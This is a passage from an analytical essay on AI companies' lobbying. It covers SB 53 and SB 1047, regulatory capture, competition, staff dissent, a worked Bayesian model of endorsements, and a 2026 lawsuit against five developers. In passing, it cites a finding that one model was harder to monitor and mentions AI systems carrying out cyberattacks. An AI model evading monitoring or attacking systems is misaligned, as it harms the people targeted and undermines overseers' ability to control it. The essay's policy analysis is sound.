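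The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's original charge, because SB 53's main duties can't ruin a start-up they don't cover. It doesn't answer the subtler charge that Anthropic backed the bill to burden its large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while large rivals with thinner frameworks had more to do. But a company that sincerely thought frameworks made AI safer would also want its rivals to publish them, so the endorsement can't show which motive Anthropic had.

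The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", like the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval.

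Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computation, but he expected more than one or a few companies to survive. Kahn agreed with him on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation doesn't have to end in monopoly, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where training costs already keep most companies out and losing even one more competitor would matter.

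Sacks has his own interests as an investor, but they don't refute his argument, just as a company's savings don't refute its objection to a law. He would find better evidence outside SB 53. In July 2026, Anthropic asked for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation, which would burden Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic very little. Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, though Quartz reports that he would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

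A company sincerely concerned about China would make the same requests. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and that no other frontier developer had done so. If he is right, Anthropic has acted on this concern at its own expense.

### Testing capture against SB 1047 and the experts

OpenAI, Google and Meta, among the largest AI companies, all objected to SB 1047, a demanding bill, while Elon Musk, whose xAI was then a newcomer, endorsed it. Under Stigler's theory, one would expect roughly the reverse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies in general have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, though the large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

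Big AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the idea that they welcome any strict rule, but weaker evidence about whether they would welcome rules that keep newcomers out. The bill would have done little to keep newcomers out, because it left small developers alone and relied partly on liability, which is most frightening to a company with a lot of money to lose. The licence that Altman described to the Senate in 2023 would be a better test, but OpenAI does not ask for one in its 2026 blueprint. The debate over SB 1047 also doesn't clear Anthropic of wanting such rules, because Anthropic leaned in favour of the bill.

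Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) through 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts in government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that industry had no part in.

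Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what Sacks described. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the companies had.

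The experts gave several explanations for why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought that some companies sincerely believed in protecting public health and safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted their existing practices written into law, so that they would face few new costs while competitors had to reach the same level. This second explanation is the subtler version of the charge against Anthropic, and the expert gave it more than a year before SB 53 passed.

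Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting meant shaping which problems and solutions legislators consider, for example by publishing voluntary frameworks that later become the starting point for a law. Wei and colleagues added, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

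The study's interviews might well produce different answers if they were repeated today. One expert said that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, since Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. Only four experts considered donations an important channel, but they were interviewed two years before the AI super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms.

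Other researchers see capture as broader and further advanced. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on the companies they regulate for expertise. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, many involving how companies frame public debate. This count shows attempts at influence, but not capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because it doesn't establish that each attempt led to a worse policy.

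If regulatory capture is defined so broadly that a company can be guilty of it by either supporting or opposing strict rules, an assessor can't tell from the company's position whether the charge is true. The assessor has to look at what the rule would do to the company and its competitors.

### Competition

Safety work takes time and money, and a company that pays for it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its general pledge to pause. A company that refuses to act alone for this reason isn't necessarily cynical, but it should welcome a law that binds every competitor, because the law would remove its disadvantage.

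From 2023 to 2025, AI companies mostly did not support rules that would also have bound their competitors. SB 1047 would have covered all of the largest American developers, yet most of them objected to it. They could argue that a California law would not restrain developers in China. That argument is weaker for the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company selling AI in Europe. Several of them also lobbied against the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

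The companies' conduct in 2026 better fits the view that competition is their main worry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law, both want a federal law, and leaders of several companies say they would slow down if everyone did. OpenAI's refusal to let evaluators block a release is still puzzling if competition is its main worry, since every developer would face the same power. One possible explanation is that a power to block dangerous models will usually affect the most capable model first, so the leading company has more to lose than those behind it.

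Competition law gives companies another reason to want a statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Whatever the merits of that case, companies that agree privately on a pause risk being sued, and that risk would be much smaller if a law required the pause.

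Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage on their own. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and later delayed its next training run. OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court in September 2026 to bar it from developing new ones without outside oversight. It said it would not resume until more safeguards were in place. These sacrifices were limited, and OpenAI paused under legal pressure. Competition seems to restrict how much a company will give up by itself, but companies can still differ considerably within that limit.

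### Division inside the company

A company's research, promises and lobbying may conflict because different people are responsible for them. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought that some people in the industry sincerely support regulation, but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their positions.

There is good evidence of disagreement among staff. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047 in September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* puts the number at 113 and cites a San Francisco Standard count that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta). Chris Olah, a co-founder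 of Anthropic, was among the supporters, though Anthropic itself never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

Thirty-seven people are a tiny share of those companies' employees. Colleagues who agreed with management had no need to write a letter, and some who disagreed may have been afraid to sign one. The letter therefore shows that some employees disagreed with management, but not how many.

Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given over $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance. This super PAC supports tighter safety rules and opposes Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman backs. The sum is small beside the Brockmans' $25 million, but Brockman later withdrew a further gift of the same size in response to employees' objections.

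Anthropic's employees appear to disagree less with their leaders. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that five employees had given a total of $2.2 million to Public First, the pro-regulation network to which Amodei gave $1 million. Another 45 had given a total of $254,000 directly to Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress.

OpenAI defends itself with a version of this explanation. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* replies that this omits the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy also believe that he picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied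 it when asked. Their failure to deny it is weak evidence, but if the story is true, the split at OpenAI was partly within the team responsible for its official policy, not just between the company and a wealthy individual.

Disagreement inside a company explains its contradictory conduct better than it excuses it, because a chief executive can overrule a lobbyist. If the researchers' warnings and the lobbyists' letters contradict each other for years, management has chosen to accept the contradiction. The explanation is more useful for making predictions, because when the people who won the internal arguments leave, the company's past positions become a poorer guide to its future ones.

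### Observations that would separate the explanations

Much of what companies do has several possible explanations. For example, an honest company, a safetywashing one and one seeking to burden its rivals might all endorse a mild transparency law. The observations below are more useful for telling these explanations apart. "Capture" here means the classic kind, in which large companies seek rules that keep competitors out.

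| Observation | Fits best with | Counts against | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a costly rule that binds the company most | Honest disagreement, competition | Safetywashing | Partly: Anthropic proposed one in June 2026, but as a plan, not as a bill close to passing |
| Softens its opposition once legislators meet its objections | Honest disagreement | Safetywashing | Yes: Anthropic on SB 1047 |
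| Keeps opposing a bill after legislators meet its objections | Safetywashing | Honest disagreement | No clear case; OpenAI asked for no amendments to SB 1047 |
| Asks for an exemption for smaller rivals | Honest disagreement | Capture | Yes: Anthropic on SB 53 |
| Seeks rules that burden rivals and cost it little | Capture | None decisively | Yes: Anthropic on chip exports and distillation |
| Objects to a rule that would bind its main rivals too | Safetywashing, honest disagreement | Competition, capture | Yes: OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047 |
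| Accepts a large cost that its rivals avoid | Honest disagreement | Competition | Partly: Anthropic withheld Mythos |
| Supports a rule in public and resists it in private | Safetywashing, internal division | Honest disagreement | Reported by journalists; documents are rare |
| Staff publicly oppose the company's position | Internal division | Any single motive | Yes: the 2024 letter and the 2026 donations |

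Anthropic appears so often partly because it has stated so many positions. Google and Meta have said much less about particular clauses, so an assessor has less evidence for or against them.

### How far one endorsement should change a judgement

A simple calculation can show how much a piece of evidence should change an assessor's view of a company. Suppose the company is either sincere, meaning it will make real sacrifices for safety, or strategic, meaning it supports only what helps its business. The assessor starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5.

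The company then endorses a mild law. Suppose a sincere company would do so with probability 0.8 and a strategic one with probability 0.6, since the law is popular and easy to comply with. If the starting odds are even, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the company is sincere rises only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57.

Now suppose the law is costly. Even a sincere company might find fault with it, so say it would endorse the law with probability 0.3, while a strategic company would do so with probability 0.05. If the company endorses the law, the probability that it is sincere rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 0.86. Both kinds of company are less likely to endorse this law, but the size of the update depends on the ratio between their probabilities, which is now six to one.

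The table adds some other cases. All the numbers are invented.

| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Sincerity, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a mild law | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Declines to endorse a mild law | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Endorses a costly law | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Declines to endorse a costly law | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Endorses a costly law that hurts rivals more | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
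| Endorses a costly law that has little chance of passing | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Still opposes a law after its objections are met | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

If a company declines to endorse a costly law, the probability that it is sincere falls only to 0.42, because most sincere companies would also decline. The probability falls lower if the law is mild. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 therefore should not, by itself, have changed a neutral person's opinion much, but its attempt a year later to avoid the much lighter SB 53 should have counted for more.

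The value of a company's endorsement of a law that would hurt it also depends on why the endorsement might be insincere. If the law would hurt rivals more, a strategic company has a reason to back it, and the result falls from 0.86 to 0.60. If the law is unlikely to pass, the company risks almost nothing by supporting it, and the result is 0.55.

Under Anthropic's June proposal, a fine of just 0.1% of the company's reported $65 billion in yearly revenue would be $65 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The proposed law would therefore be costly, but Anthropic's support for it will be strong evidence only if the company still supports a similar law when Congress is close to passing it.

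The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.2 that the company is sincere reaches only 0.25 after the mild endorsement and 0.60 after the costly one, while someone who starts at 0.8 reaches 0.84 and 0.96. Sacks and Hoffman could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about Anthropic if they started from different probabilities.

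A company that has endorsed one transparency law will probably endorse the next two, whatever its motives, if they copy the first law's wording. The second and third endorsements should therefore count for very little, even though three mild endorsements would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.70 if each were independent of the others.

Real companies are also more complicated than either description. A developer may accept some costs for safety and refuse others, or its researchers may be sincere while its lobbyists act strategically. The calculation still helps to check whether a piece of evidence deserves the attention it gets.

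### The charge of hypocrisy and the November 2026 lawsuit

When a company warns that AI is dangerous and then opposes a law to control AI, critics often call the company a hypocrite. Even if they are right, the contradiction doesn't show which position is insincere. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought the danger was real and faulted OpenAI for opposing regulation. People who dismiss the warnings as hype could cite the same opposition as proof that the company never believed its own warnings.

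Hypocrisy also doesn't refute a company's research or its argument against a rule. An accountant who files her own taxes late may still be right about an error in a client's return. What OpenAI's lobbyists were doing at the time has no bearing on whether its finding that Astra was harder to monitor is true, and its complaint about fifty different state laws has to be judged on the laws themselves.

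When a company says one thing and does another, that is evidence about its reliability, which matters most where outsiders have to take its word. They hardly need to trust the company if a paper describes its methods well enough for other people to repeat the experiment. They need to trust it much more when it redacts a risk report, describes its private lobbying or promises to delay a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the company has a record of inconsistency, a legislator should discount what it says in those cases or ask for an outside check.

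In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco over dangers the companies themselves had warned about. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and they say the threat from these models has forced them to divert resources from their other work.

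Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders. In 2015 Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at about 25%. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

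These quotations are evidence of what the two men believed, or wanted others to think they believed, but they are poor evidence that any present model is dangerous. Altman's remark was 11 years old, and Amodei was estimating how the whole future of AI would go. To show danger, the plaintiffs will need the other part of their case, about incidents in which AI systems carried out cyberattacks.

The plaintiffs' argument is still a fair challenge to anyone who says that a company can't stop alone, because the order they seek would stop five of the leading developers at once. A company that opposed the order on competitive grounds would have to point to developers it doesn't cover, mainly in China, or to American companies that might take the five defendants' place. The company could also object, without hypocrisy, that a court order against all new models is much less targeted than the testing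 laws it supports.

The suit has made it riskier for executives to speak candidly about AI. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, a chief executive who warned about AI risked little beyond some bad press. Now plaintiffs may quote the warning in court. An executive who still gives such warnings therefore provides better evidence of believing them than one who gave them in 2023. Silence will be harder to interpret, because the executive may have changed their mind or may only be following a lawyer's advice.
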